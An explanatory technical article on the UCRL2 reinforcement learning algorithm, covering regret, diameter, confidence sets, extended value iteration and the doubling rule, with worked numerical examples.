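# UCRL2: optimistic exploration of unknown Markov decision processes, and the algorithms built on it

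## What problem does UCRL2 solve, and how is its success measured?

UCRL2 is an algorithm for reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act from the rewards its actions bring. Jaksch, Ortner and Auer (2010) introduced it in *Near-optimal Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning* and proved a limit on how much reward it can lose while it learns. UCRL stands for "upper confidence bound for reinforcement learning". Upper confidence bounds are a technique taken from work on a simpler problem, the multi-armed bandit.

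The environment is a Markov decision process (MDP) with S states and A actions. At each step the learner sees the current state, chooses an action, receives a random reward between 0 and 1, and moves to a next state. The mean reward and the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. The learner knows S and A but not the mean rewards or the transition probabilities. It has no simulator and cannot reset the environment, so it must learn what actions do by taking them in one uninterrupted run, continuing from whatever state it reaches.

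A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state. Its average reward, or gain, written ρ, is the reward per step it earns in the long run. The highest average reward that any policy achieves is ρ*.

### A two-state example

The following MDP has the same form as one that Jaksch and colleagues use in their proofs, with numbers filled in. It has two states, "low" and "high", which give rewards of 0 and 1 per step. In low, the learner chooses between a slow and a fast action, which differ only in their probability of leading to high.

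| State | Action | Reward | Probability that low comes next | Probability that high comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| low | slow | 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| low | fast | 0 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| high | either | 1 | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Suppose the learner always plays fast, and let p be the share of time it spends in high. In the long run it must enter high as often as it leaves, so (1 − p) × 0.15 = p × 0.10, which gives p = 0.6. Since only high gives a reward, the average reward is 0.6. The same calculation for the slow action gives 0.5. So ρ* = 0.6, and the optimal policy is to play fast.

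The average reward is the same from either starting state, but a learner that starts in high is still better off. The bias h of a state measures this head start: the total reward gained or lost in the long run by starting there. Dai (2022), in *On Reward Structures of Markov Decision Processes*, gives the equation that ties the bias to the average reward. For a fixed policy with mean rewards r and transition probabilities p,

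h(s) = r(s) − ρ + Σ p(s′|s) h(s′), with the sum over all next states s′.

For the state high under the optimal policy, this becomes h(high) = 1 − 0.6 + 0.9 h(high) + 0.1 h(low). Rearranging gives 0.1 × (h(high) − h(low)) = 0.4, so high is worth 4 more than low. The difference is the reward missed while getting from low to high. That takes 1/0.15, or 6⅔, steps on average, which earn no reward, whereas the same number of steps at the long-run average of 0.6 per step would earn 6⅔ × 0.6 = 4.

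The equation determines only the differences between biases, so adding any constant to all of them gives another solution. If the constant is chosen so that the biases, weighted by the time spent in each state, average to zero, then h(high) = 1.6 and h(low) = −2.4. The optimal policy started in low then collects a total reward of about 0.6T − 2.4 over T steps. The span of the bias, sp(h), is the largest bias minus the smallest, which is 4 here regardless of the constant.

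### Regret

The regret of a learner after T steps is

T × ρ* − (the sum of the T rewards it received).

In the example the benchmark for 1,000 steps is 600. A learner that starts in low and always plays slow collects 497.5 on average, for an expected regret of 102.5, and this figure grows by 0.1 with each further step. The optimal policy itself has an expected regret of 2.4 from the same start, because the benchmark makes no allowance for a poor starting state. Jaksch and colleagues point out that this slack is small in general: even with full knowledge of the MDP, the best expected total differs from Tρ* by no more than the order of the diameter, a quantity defined below. (In a single run luck matters more, since the total reward can fluctuate by something like √T.)

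The goal is regret that grows more slowly than T, because the average loss per step then shrinks towards zero. Researchers usually compare algorithms by how slowly their regret grows.

Much of the older theory measured the quality of the learner's final policy, whereas regret also counts the reward lost during learning. Suppose that a learner in the example tosses a coin between slow and fast for 10,000 steps, then always chooses fast. Its final policy is optimal, but during the coin-tossing it left low with probability 0.125 per step, earned about 0.556 per step on average, and lost roughly 440 in total compared with the optimal policy. Evaluating only the final policy would miss this loss. If the rewards stand for something real, such as the output of a plant that keeps running while its controller learns, the loss is real even if it happened during exploration. Regret also covers the whole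 run, which avoids having to choose when learning stops, a point on which there is no agreement.

The choice of 10,000 is not absurdly cautious either. After 100 tries of each action in low, the difference between the two observed frequencies still has a standard deviation of about 0.047, nearly as large as the true difference of 0.05. A learner that commits at that point will quite often choose the wrong action and lose 0.1 on every later step. This is the dilemma between exploration and exploitation, and regret measures the losses from exploring and from committing to the wrong action on the same scale.

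### Diameter, and why traps are fatal

How much a mistake costs depends on how hard it is to undo. Jaksch and colleagues capture this with the diameter D. For every ordered pair of different states, take the policy that gets from the first to the second in the fewest steps on average; D is the largest of these averages:

D = max over s ≠ s′ of min over policies π of E[steps from s to s′ under π].

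In the example, the quickest way from low to high is the fast action, which takes 6⅔ steps on average. The way back takes an average of 1/0.10 = 10 steps whatever the learner does, so D = 10. The diameter counts the trip from high to low even though a sensible learner would avoid it.

The span of an optimal policy's bias never exceeds the diameter D. In the example, the span is 4 and the diameter is 10. A learner in the worst state can reach the best one within D steps on average, and since no reward is above 1, it misses at most D in reward on the way. The span can be much smaller than D, and later algorithms try to take advantage of that.

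An MDP with a finite diameter is called communicating. In such an MDP, ρ* is the same from every starting state, so Tρ* is a well-defined benchmark. The diameter can still be arbitrarily large, because a single state may be hard to reach under every policy.

If some state cannot be left, D is infinite, and no algorithm can guarantee small regret. Suppose the start state has two actions, left and right. One leads to a state that gives a reward of 1 at every step, the other to a state that always gives 0, and neither state has an exit. Before its first choice, the learner cannot tell which is which. If it goes left with probability q, it chooses wrongly with probability q in one version of this MDP and 1 − q in the other, and at least one of these probabilities is ½ or more. A wrong choice loses all T rewards, so for any algorithm the expected regret is T/2 or more in at least one version.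 Brafman and Tennenholtz (2002) make the same point in *R-max*: a learner without prior knowledge cannot conclude that an action is good until it has tried the others.

If each of the two end states also had an action that led back to the start with probability 1/1000 and otherwise changed nothing, the diameter would be 1,001. A wrong first turn would then lose the learner roughly a thousand rewards instead of all of them, which is small over a million steps. The diameter D therefore reflects how much reward a mistake can lose, so one should expect it to appear in any regret bound of this kind.

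Another option is to allow traps and lower the benchmark. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (Kearns and Singh, 2002) does this for MDPs with parts that cannot be left, by comparing the learner with what a policy earns from its worst starting state. Brafman and Tennenholtz adopt the same convention and argue that it is the only reasonable one. But in the example with two dead ends, the worst starting state pays 0, so the benchmark is 0 and every learner meets it. Brafman and Tennenholtz themselves think their results are mainly interesting when every state is reachable from every other state. Assuming a finite diameter seems a more honest way to state that restriction.

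The assumption does exclude one seemingly harmless case, in which the state space includes a state that no policy can reach. UCRL2 cannot handle such states. No finite amount of data rules out a tiny probability of reaching one, and as long as that possibility remains, an optimistic algorithm assigns the unseen state the maximum reward.

### Optimism, from bandits to MDPs

UCRL2 handles exploration by optimism, an idea that is easiest to see in the multi-armed bandit. A bandit is an MDP with a single state: the learner repeatedly picks one of several "arms", each with its own unknown mean reward, and nothing else changes. A well-known rule of the UCB (upper confidence bound) family computes for each arm

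(average reward so far) + √(2 ln t / n),

where t is the number of steps so far and n the number of times the learner has pulled that arm, and then picks the arm with the highest result. The second term is the width of a confidence interval, so the sum is a value that the true mean is unlikely to exceed.

Suppose that after 1,000 steps arm X has an average of 0.6 from 900 pulls and arm Y has an average of 0.5 from 100. The upper bounds are about 0.72 for X and 0.87 for Y, so the rule picks Y even though its average is lower. If Y really is worse and its average stays at 0.5, about 180 more pulls bring its bound below that of X, and the learner goes back to X. If Y is as good as its upper bound, the learner loses no reward by pulling it. If it is not, each pull narrows the interval and helps correct the error. A pessimistic learner can't correct its error in this way, because it never retries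 an arm it wrongly thinks is bad.

In an MDP, an action also affects which state the learner visits next, so the bandit rule fails in several ways. In the two-state example, slow and fast both give a reward of 0. A bandit algorithm run separately in each state on the immediate rewards would rate them equally and never learn to prefer fast, whose only advantage is the state that follows. The learner also cannot test an uncertain action in a distant state until it gets there, which may take up to D steps on average even by the best route, and more if it does not yet know the route.

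Treating each policy as a bandit arm fails because there are too many policies. With 20 states and 4 actions in each, there are 4²⁰ policies, about a trillion, and the regret of bandit algorithms grows with the square root of the number of arms. This approach also wastes information, since two policies that agree in most states share most of their data. Nor does a single pull reveal a policy's average reward. The policy may need a start-up period to reach the states where it does well, and a learner that changes policy too often keeps losing reward during start-up periods.

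UCRL2 instead applies optimism to the MDP as a whole. It considers every MDP that fits the observations so far, looks for the one with the highest achievable average reward, and follows that MDP's best policy. If a rarely tried action might lead to a good state, that possibility raises the value of the states from which the learner can reach the action, and the policy directs the learner there to try it.

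### Earlier algorithms

Before UCRL2, the E3 algorithm of Kearns and Singh (short for "Explicit Explore or Exploit") already had guarantees for learning in an unknown MDP. Its bounds on the number of steps are polynomial in the relevant quantities. E3 counts a state as known once it has tried every action there often enough for the observed frequencies to be reliable. In an unknown state, it takes the action it has tried least. In a known state, it uses its partial model to compute one plan for collecting reward and another for reaching an unknown state, and Kearns and Singh prove that at least one of these plans is good.

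Brafman and Tennenholtz's R-Max replaces the two plans with one. Its model sends every action without enough data to a fictitious state that gives the maximum reward forever. The best plan in this model either earns nearly the optimal reward in the real MDP or has a reasonable chance of trying an action without enough data. Researchers had used optimistic starting values for years because they tended to work, and this argument justified the practice formally. But the optimism of R-Max is rather crude. An action one observation short of the threshold still leads to the fictitious state, and once it reaches the threshold, the model uses the observed frequencies as if they were the true probabilities.

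In their basic form, both algorithms need to know the ε-return mixing time of an optimal policy in advance. This is the number of steps after which the policy's expected average reward is within ε of its long-run value, and stays there, from any starting state. In the two-state example, the optimal policy's expected average reward over T steps, starting in low, is about 2.4/T below its long-run value of 0.6. The mixing time is therefore 240 steps for ε = 0.01 and 2,400 for ε = 0.001. Unlike the diameter, the mixing time grows without limit as ε shrinks, and there is no obvious way to determine it without knowing the MDP.

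Kearns and Singh avoid needing the mixing time as an input by running the algorithm with a guess of 1, then 2, then 3, and so on. Nothing indicates when to stop, so the guess eventually becomes far too large, and computation becomes exponential in the true mixing time. Brafman and Tennenholtz do not consider this very serious, since it happens only after exponentially many steps of near-optimal behaviour. Auer and Ortner, in *Logarithmic Online Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning*, are more concerned and prefer an algorithm that needs the mixing time only in its proof.

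The more serious weakness is how slowly the guarantees for E3 and R-Max approach the optimum. They require a number of steps that grows at least as fast as 1/ε³ to bring the average reward within ε of the optimum. So after T steps the average is within about T^(−1/3) of the optimum, which gives a regret bound of order T^(2/3). Jaksch and colleagues call this the best case, because the mixing time also grows as ε shrinks, which makes the exponent worse. For a million steps, T^(2/3) is 10,000, while √T is 1,000.

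Model-based Interval Estimation (MBIE) works more like UCRL2. Strehl and Littman first proved its efficiency in *A Theoretical Analysis of Model-Based Interval Estimation*. MBIE computes an optimistic policy from confidence intervals, so its optimism fades gradually as data come in. But the analysis concerns discounted rewards, where a reward k steps ahead is weighted by γ^k for some γ below 1, so effectively only a limited number of future steps matters. It also measures loss only in the states the learner actually visits, whereas regret against Tρ* compares the learner with an optimal policy that may be in better states. Jaksch and colleagues show the difference with the case γ = 0. In the two-state example, a learner that always plays slow would have no loss under this measure, since no action in low gives an immediate reward, but its regret against Tρ* would still grow by 0.1 per step.

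UCRL2's direct predecessor is UCRL, which Auer and Ortner published in 2007. Like UCRL2, it follows an optimal policy for the most favourable plausible MDP, uses undiscounted rewards and doesn't need a mixing time as input. Its expected regret grows only logarithmically with T, but the bound contains the fifth power of the number of states and the inverse square of the gap between the best and the second-best average reward, so it is weak when two policies are nearly equally good. The proof also requires every policy to reach every state, which is a severe restriction. If the two-state example had a third action in low, "wait", that always left the learner in low, a policy that always waits would never get from low to high. The guarantee would then no longer apply, even though a learner could choose other actions. The diameter would still be 10, because it depends only on the fastest policy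 for getting from each state to another.

Auer and Ortner ended their paper by asking whether the analysis could be based on the fastest policy instead of the slowest. The 2010 result bounds the regret of UCRL2 in any communicating MDP. With a probability as close to 1 as the user chooses, the regret after T steps is at most of order DS√(AT), up to logarithmic factors. The algorithm does not need D as an input.

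## How does UCRL2 decide which models remain plausible?

UCRL2's optimism works only while the true MDP is in its set of plausible models. If the set excludes the true MDP, the best remaining model may have an optimal average reward below ρ*, and the learner may stop trying an action that it needs. If the set is larger than necessary, the learner wastes steps on models that its data already make very unlikely. UCRL2 leaves a wide margin against excluding the true MDP, which makes its set much too large.

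### Estimates and widths

For each state-action pair, UCRL2 records the number of visits n (how many times it has chosen that action in that state), the sum of the rewards it received, and the number of times each next state followed. It divides the reward sum and the next-state counts by n to get an estimated mean reward r̂ and a vector p̂ of estimated transition probabilities.

Suppose the learner in the two-state example has played fast 100 times in low and reached high 17 times. Its estimate p̂ is then 0.83 for low and 0.17 for high, while the true probabilities are 0.85 and 0.15. UCRL2 measures such errors by the L1 distance, the sum of the absolute differences, which here is 0.02 + 0.02 = 0.04. The L1 distance between two probability distributions is at most 2, and equals 2 only when they have no outcome in common.

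A model with mean rewards r̃ (between 0 and 1) and transition probabilities p̃ is plausible at step t if it satisfies two conditions for every state-action pair:

|r̃ − r̂| ≤ √(7 log(2SAt/δ) / (2n))

‖p̃ − p̂‖₁ ≤ √(14 S log(2At/δ) / n)

Here ‖·‖₁ is the L1 norm, log is the natural logarithm, and δ is the failure probability the user allows. The right-hand sides are the widths of the two confidence sets. Apart from the slow growth of the logarithm, quadrupling the visits to a pair halves both widths. For a pair with no visits, the formulas use n = 1, which makes both sets so wide that they exclude nothing. UCRL2 recomputes the sets only just before choosing a new policy, so t is the step at which that policy starts.

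### Where the factor S comes from

The second width is based on a 2003 inequality by Weissman and colleagues, which bounds the probability that observed frequencies are far from the true distribution in L1 distance.

Take three next states with true probabilities (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and observed frequencies (0.56, 0.31, 0.13). The L1 distance is 0.06 + 0.01 + 0.07 = 0.14. The first two states came up too often by 0.07 in total, and the third too rarely by the same amount, because both sets of numbers add up to 1. So the L1 distance is always twice the largest excess of any group of states:

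‖p̂ − p‖₁ = 2 × max over groups B of (p̂(B) − p(B)).

An L1 error of ε or more therefore requires some group whose observed frequency is too high by at least ε/2. Each of the n visits counts as 1 if it leads into a given group and 0 otherwise, so the group's observed frequency is the average of these n values. Hoeffding's inequality bounds the probability that an average of independent bounded values is far from its mean. Here, the probability that the observed frequency is too high by at least ε/2 is at most exp(−2n(ε/2)²) = exp(−nε²/2).

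With S states there are 2^S groups. The empty group and the group of all states never show an excess, which leaves 2^S − 2. The probability that at least one of several events occurs is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound), so

P(‖p̂ − p‖₁ ≥ ε) ≤ (2^S − 2) exp(−nε²/2).

To push the right-hand side below some small number η, it is enough to choose

ε = √(2 (S log 2 + log(1/η)) / n).

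The number of groups is exponential in S, but the width depends on the logarithm of that number, so S appears as a factor under the square root. This improves on Auer and Ortner's original UCRL, which puts a separate interval around each transition probability. The errors of those S intervals can add up, giving an L1 error proportional to S instead of √S.

Jaksch and colleagues choose η = δ/(20SAt⁷), so the width becomes √(2 log(2^S × 20SAt⁷/δ) / n). They then round it up to the simpler √(14 S log(2At/δ) / n), in which 14 is 2 times the exponent 7. The proof that the true MDP stays in the set does not need this rounding, which makes the width considerably larger because S, which had multiplied only log 2, now multiplies the whole logarithm, including the part that grows with t.

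The factor S also reflects the worst case for the number of possible next states. In *Tightening Exploration in Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning*, Bourel, Maillard and Talebi (2020) point out that L1 sets need an upper limit on this number, and that without further knowledge the only safe limit is S. In a grid with 100 cells, where a move can end in at most 4 of them, only 2⁴ groups of next states can differ in frequency, but UCRL2's bound allows for 2¹⁰⁰. Bourel and colleagues consider it difficult to make L1 bounds adapt to the actual number of possible next states.

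### The probability of failure

By the two-sided Hoeffding inequality, the average of n rewards differs from its mean by ε or more with probability at most 2 exp(−2nε²). Jaksch and colleagues derive the reward width by setting this bound to δ/(60SAt⁷), solving for ε, and again rounding up.

Both inequalities assume that n is fixed in advance, but in UCRL2, n depends on what the learner has already seen. For example, a learner that abandons an action after a run of bad outcomes tends to stop with an estimate that is too low. Jaksch and colleagues therefore require the bounds to hold for every count from 1 to t − 1 and for all SA state-action pairs, and add up the failure probabilities.

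| Event at step t | Limit for transitions | Limit for rewards |
|---|---|---|
| The bound fails for one pair and one fixed count | δ/(20SAt⁷) | δ/(60SAt⁷) |
| The bound fails for one pair at any count | δ/(20SAt⁶) | δ/(60SAt⁶) |
| The bound fails for any pair at any count | δ/(20t⁶) | δ/(60t⁶) |

The last two entries add up to δ/(15t⁶), which is an upper bound on the probability that the true MDP is missing from the set at step t. Summing this bound over all steps gives less than 0.07δ. With δ = 0.05, the probability that the true MDP stays plausible throughout an endless run is therefore above 99.6%.

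At step 10,000 alone, the limit on the failure probability is about 3 × 10⁻²⁷, far stricter than any user would ask for. The regret proof uses the high power of t because it counts a loss of up to t for a failure at step t and must hold for all run lengths T at once. But the seventh power of t inside the logarithm widens every confidence set.

Adding up failure probabilities over visit counts also makes the confidence sets larger than necessary. The estimates after 500 and 501 visits are nearly identical, so they usually fall outside their confidence bounds together, and the union bound counts nearly the same failure twice. Bourel and colleagues blame this step for part of UCRL2's poor performance in practice and replace it with inequalities that hold for all visit counts at once.

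### How wide the sets are in practice

Take an MDP with S = 6 states and A = 2 actions at step t = 10,000, with δ = 0.05. The transition width is

√(14 × 6 × log(2 × 2 × 10,000/0.05) / n) = √(84 × 13.59 / n) ≈ √(1,142/n).

The same calculation for rewards gives about √(53.8/n).

| Visits n | Reward width | Transition width | Transition width before rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.73 | 3.38 | 1.24 |
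| 286 | 0.43 | 2.00 | 0.73 |
| 833 | 0.25 | 1.17 | 0.43 |
| 1,142 | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.37 |
| 5,000 | 0.10 | 0.48 | 0.18 |

The L1 distance between two probability distributions is at most 2, so the transition condition excludes no models until a state-action pair has had about 285 visits. Even then, it excludes only models that put nearly all the probability on next states the learner has never observed after that pair. The width falls below 1 after about 1,142 visits. If the learner spread its 10,000 steps evenly over the 12 pairs, each pair would have about 833 visits and a width of 1.17, more than half the maximum distance of 2.

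If visits are spread evenly, the widths of all 12 pairs stay above 2 for roughly the first 3,100 steps. During this period, every set of transition probabilities is plausible, so only the reward estimates can influence the choice of policy. Without the rounding, the period would last about 320 steps.

The last column of the table shows what the rounding costs. At step 10,000, the rounded width requires about 7.4 times as many visits as the unrounded one for the same precision. At this size it even gives back most of what the L1 inequality gained: six separate Hoeffding intervals with the same total failure probability would allow an L1 error of at most √(1,358/n), not much more than UCRL2's √(1,142/n). In the unrounded width, the term S log 2 would not overtake 7 log t at this step with fewer than 94 states, so for small MDPs the number of states hardly matters. (For very large S, the unrounded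 width grows with √S as well.)

The reward widths are not as loose, but they could also be tighter. For the same S, A and δ, UCRL2's reward width is 0.23 after 1,000 visits, while a Hoeffding-type bound that Bourel and colleagues use gives a width below 0.1.

The widths also grow slowly with t when the number of visits stays fixed. If a state-action pair remains at 1,142 visits until step 1,000,000, its transition width grows from 1.00 to about 1.16. This expands the set of plausible models for the pair, much as the upper bound of a neglected arm rises in the bandit rule, so UCRL2 may eventually try the pair again.

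### The shape of the set

With three possible next states, every probability distribution corresponds to a point in a triangle, where each corner represents certainty about one next state. With more states, the triangle becomes a higher-dimensional shape called the probability simplex. The confidence set is the part of the simplex within a given L1 distance of p̂.

Filippi, Cappé and Garivier (2010), in *Optimism in Reinforcement Learning and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, draw the L1 region around p̂ = (0.15, 0.2, 0.65) with a width of 0.2. Moving probability x from one state to another lowers one entry by x and raises another by x, which gives an L1 distance of 2x. A width of 0.2 therefore allows a shift of up to 0.1. Shifting 0.1 between two of the three states can be done in six ways, and the resulting points, such as (0.05, 0.2, 0.75), are the corners of a hexagon around p̂. If the width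 were 0.4, some corners would require taking 0.2 from the first state, which has only 0.15, so the edge of the triangle where that state's probability is zero would cut off part of the hexagon.

In any dimension the set has flat sides and a finite number of corners. The expected value of the next state is largest at a corner, so planning over the set takes little computation. But Filippi and colleagues see a drawback in the corners. Suppose the third state in their example is by far the best and the first two are almost equally bad. The most favourable distribution shifts 0.1 of the probability to the third state from whichever of the other two is slightly worse, so a tiny change in their estimated values can move it from (0.05, 0.2, 0.75) to (0.15, 0.1, 0.75).

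UCRL2 builds one such set for each state-action pair, and a plausible model can combine any member of one set with any member of another. Separate sets make sense because UCRL2 assumes no link between pairs, so visits to one pair give no information about another's transition probabilities. A pair with 5,000 visits should have a narrower set than a pair with 50. Separate sets also let the planner search for the best distribution one pair at a time.

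Because UCRL2 constrains each state-action pair separately, its set of plausible models includes those in which every pair deviates from its estimate by the full confidence width in the learner's favour. For 12 pairs with independent errors, that is far less likely than one error of this size, and a joint set could exclude many such models. UCRL2 keeps them and, because it chooses optimistically, selects exactly these combinations.

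### Rare transitions

The L1 condition allows the same shift of probability towards any next state, whether the learner has observed that state often or never. But after n visits, the observed frequency of a transition with true probability p has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)/n). For n = 1,000, this is about 0.016 when p = 0.5 and 0.003 when p = 0.01. The estimate for the rarer transition is therefore about five times as precise, but UCRL2 does not use this difference.

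Part of the loss comes from simplifying the inequality of Weissman and colleagues. *Concentration Inequalities for the Empirical Distribution of Discrete Distributions* (Mardia, Jiao and colleagues, 2018) restates the full form, in which the exponent is −nφε²/4. Here φ depends on how evenly the probability can be split between two groups of next states. It equals 2 if each group can have probability ½, which gives the version above, and it is larger otherwise. If one next state has probability 0.99, φ is about 4.7, and the same width requires less than half as many visits. The true distribution is unknown, so UCRL2 uses φ = 2 everywhere.

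The effect is greatest for transitions that never happen. Filippi and colleagues test algorithms on RiverSwim, which has six states in a row and two actions, swimming left or right. Each action moves the swimmer by at most one state, and the largest reward is at the far right. This MDP has the same S and A as the numerical example. After 1,142 visits to a pair at the left end, the learner has never seen a jump to the sixth state, but a width of 1.00 still allows a plausible model to give that jump a probability of one half. If that were the true probability, the chance of never seeing the jump in 1,142 visits would be 2⁻¹¹⁴². Seeing no jump in that many visits rules out probabilities above about 0.06, even at the extreme confidence level that UCRL2 uses for a single pair and count.

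The largest plausible probability of the jump falls slowly with more visits. To bring it down to 0.01, UCRL2 needs a width of 0.02 and therefore nearly 3 million visits, even if the logarithm stopped growing. Counting the jumps directly would take about 7,300 visits at the same confidence level. Filippi and colleagues also note the opposite error, in which a plausible model contradicts the data by giving probability zero to a transition that the learner has observed. This can happen if the transition's observed frequency is below half the width.

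UCRL2's guarantee requires only that the set contain the true MDP. Extra models slow learning, because UCRL2 must keep testing those that would allow high reward. Auer and Ortner had already suggested in their paper on UCRL that using the variance of the estimates would narrow the bounds. Later algorithms do this with Bernstein inequalities, including the version of UCRL2 that Fruit, Pirotta and Lazaric (2020) analyse in *Improved Analysis of UCRL2 with Empirical Bernstein Inequality*. Filippi and colleagues instead replace the L1 distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

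## How does UCRL2 find an optimistic policy, and how long does it follow it?

At the start of each phase, UCRL2 needs to find the policy and the plausible model that together give the highest average reward. There are too many policies and infinitely many plausible models to try one by one, so UCRL2 merges all the plausible models into a single MDP and solves it with a slightly modified standard planning method.

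### One MDP that contains every plausible model

This extended MDP has the same states as the original, but each action has three parts. Dai and Walter (2019), in *Maximum Expected Hitting Cost of a Markov Decision Process*, write it as (a, p′, r′), where a is an ordinary action, p′ is a plausible distribution over next states for that action, and r′ is a plausible mean reward. Choosing an action in the extended MDP therefore also means choosing its transition probabilities and mean reward from the confidence sets.

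Suppose that the data in the two-state example are consistent with slow leading from low to high with any probability from 0.02 to 0.18. The extended MDP then has one action for each probability in that range, from "slow, with probability 0.02" to "slow, with probability 0.18".

A policy for the extended MDP assigns one triple to each state. The ordinary actions in these triples form an ordinary policy, and the distributions and rewards describe how a plausible model behaves under that policy. For actions the policy never takes, the model can use the estimates. Conversely, any ordinary policy combined with any plausible model gives a policy for the extended MDP with the same average reward. So the best policy for the extended MDP provides both the optimistic model and the policy to follow in it.

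The merger works because UCRL2 has a separate confidence set for each state-action pair. With a joint set, the probabilities chosen in one state would restrict those available in another, and the extended problem would no longer be an MDP.

In the extended MDP, the best average reward is the same from every starting state, even if some plausible models have dead ends that make it depend on the starting state. Lattimore and Szepesvari explain why in *Bandit Algorithms*. For any next state, every confidence set contains a distribution that gives that state positive probability, so every state in the extended MDP is reachable from every other.

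### Extended value iteration

Value iteration computes the best expected total reward for a run of one step, then for two steps, three steps and so on, each time using the previous result. For the extended MDP the computation is

u₀(s) = 0

uᵢ₊₁(s) = max over actions a of { r̃(s,a) + max over p in P(s,a) of Σ p(s′) uᵢ(s′) }.

Here r̃(s,a) is the highest plausible mean reward, which is the smaller of 1 and the estimate plus its width. P(s,a) is the set of plausible transition distributions. Ordinary value iteration has the same outer maximum and sum, but not the inner maximum over p. The value uᵢ(s) is the most reward a learner could expect from i steps starting in s if it could pick any action and any plausible transition probabilities at each step.

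The inner maximum ranges over infinitely many distributions, but finding it is easy. If the pair's transition set has width d, a total probability of d/2 can move between next states. Each bit of probability gains most if it moves to the state with the highest value, and it costs least if it comes from the state with the lowest. This gives the following procedure, which Jaksch and colleagues take from Strehl and Littman:

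1. Sort the next states by their values uᵢ, from highest to lowest.
2. Start from the estimate p̂ and raise the probability of the best state by d/2, but not above 1.
3. The probabilities now usually add up to more than 1. Lower the probability of the worst state until the total is 1 or the worst state has probability 0.
4. If the total is still above 1, do the same with the next-worst state, and continue upwards until the total is 1.

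Take three next states with p̂ = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), values (10, 6, 0) and d = 0.4. The procedure raises the probability of the best state from 0.5 to 0.7, which brings the total to 1.2. The worst state has a probability of 0.2, exactly the surplus, so it drops to 0. The result is (0.7, 0.3, 0), whose L1 distance from the estimate is 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4. The expected value rises from

Moving 0.2 of probability from the next state with value 0 to the one with value 10 raises the expected value from 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0.2 × 0 = 6.8 to 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 6 + 0 × 0 = 8.8.

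With d = 0.8, the best state's probability would rise to 0.9. The worst state has only half of the 0.4 needed, so the rest would come from the middle state. The resulting distribution is (0.9, 0.1, 0), with an expected value of 9.6. When d is 1 or more, the best state gets all the probability in this example.

UCRL2's confidence sets are wide, so d stays at 2 or more for a long time. During that time, the best state gets probability 1, even if the learner has never seen a transition to it.

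The order of the states depends only on uᵢ, so UCRL2 sorts them only once per iteration. It then performs a number of operations proportional to S for each of the SA state-action pairs, so one iteration takes O(S²A) operations. For 1,000 states and 10 actions, that is on the order of ten million.

### A complete run

Suppose the learner in the two-state example has reached step 1,000,000 with δ = 0.05. For simplicity, assume that it knows the rewards and that its estimates equal the true transition probabilities. It has played slow in low about 19,900 times, fast in low about 318,000 times, and each action in high about as often as fast in low or slightly more. UCRL2's formula then gives a width of 0.16 for slow in low and about 0.04 for the other pairs.

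Half of each width can move to the better state. The highest plausible probability of getting from low to high is therefore 0.10 + 0.08 = 0.18 with slow and 0.15 + 0.02 = 0.17 with fast. The highest plausible probability of staying in high is 0.92. Extended value iteration produces these values:

| Update | Value of low | Value of high | Increase in low | Increase in high |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
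| 2 | 0.18 | 1.92 | 0.18 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.49 | 2.78 | 0.313 | 0.861 |
| 10 | 4.39 | 8.05 | 0.646 | 0.713 |
| 24 | 13.95 | 17.80 | 0.6916 | 0.6926 |

The values keep growing because they are total rewards over longer and longer runs. Lattimore and Szepesvari suggest subtracting the same constant from all values after each update, which avoids large numbers and does not change the policy. The increase per step settles at 0.692, the average reward of the optimistic model. The difference between the two values approaches 3.85, the span of the bias in that model.

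The resulting policy chooses the action *slow* in state *low*, although *fast* is better. This policy earns 0.692 per step in the optimistic model but 0.5 in the real MDP, where the optimal policy earns 0.6. UCRL2 chooses *slow* only because it has much less data on *slow* than on *fast*.

### When to stop iterating

UCRL2 stops the iteration when the largest increase exceeds the smallest by less than 1/√t, where t is the step at which the new phase starts:

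max over s of (uᵢ₊₁(s) − uᵢ(s)) − min over s of (uᵢ₊₁(s) − uᵢ(s)) < 1/√t.

UCRL2 then chooses, in each state, the action that attains the maximum in the update. Jaksch and colleagues prove that this policy's average reward in the optimistic model is within 1/√t of the best any policy achieves in any plausible model. At step 1,000,000 this tolerance is 0.001, and the 24th update in the example is the first to meet it.

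The tolerance only saves computation. *Variance-Aware Regret Bounds for Undiscounted Reinforcement Learning in MDPs* (2018) points out that it could be 0 if computing power were no concern. Choosing 1/√t is convenient because errors of this size add up to order √T over T steps, which does not worsen the growth rate of the regret bound.

Choosing actions based on the state values also helps distinguish between policies with the same average reward. A policy that wastes a thousand steps on its way to a good state has the same average reward as one that goes there directly. Lattimore and Szepesvari therefore stress that the algorithm needs a policy that is greedy with respect to suitable state values, not just any policy with the highest average reward.

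Ordinary value iteration does not always reach such a stopping point. Suppose there are two states, A and B, with rewards of 0 and 1, and the only action always moves the learner to the other state. The values of (A, B) are (0, 1) after one update, then (1, 1), (1, 2), (2, 2) and so on. At every update one value increases by 1 and the other by 0, so the difference between the increases stays at 1. This happens because the policy is periodic, with the learner able to return to a state only after an even number of steps.

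Extended value iteration avoids this problem because the confidence sets have width. Each update has one best state, and the inner maximisation adds some probability of moving there from every state, including the best state itself. The chosen policy can therefore stay in the best state for another step, which breaks any fixed cycle and makes the policy aperiodic. It can also reach the best state from every other state in one step, so its average reward does not depend on where it starts. Jaksch and colleagues use these facts to show that the iteration converges. If the action in the example with A and B has a width of 0.1, the learner can stay in B with probability 0.05 in the optimistic model, and the difference between the increases shrinks by 5% with each update. The argument requires a width above zero for every pair, which UCRL2's formula always provides.

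Value iteration may still converge slowly. Lattimore and Szepesvari note that it has no known polynomial bound on its running time without strong assumptions. Linear programming with the ellipsoid method is guaranteed to solve the extended MDP in polynomial time, but they strongly advise against using that method and report that value iteration works quite well in practice.

### The doubling rule

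UCRL2 keeps its policy until the data on some state-action pair have doubled. For each pair, it counts the visits before the current phase, N, and the visits during it, v. Before each step, it checks the pair it is about to play. If v has reached N, UCRL2 ends the phase and computes a new policy. For a pair never tried before the phase, one visit is enough. The first phase therefore ends as soon as UCRL2 returns to a state it has already visited.

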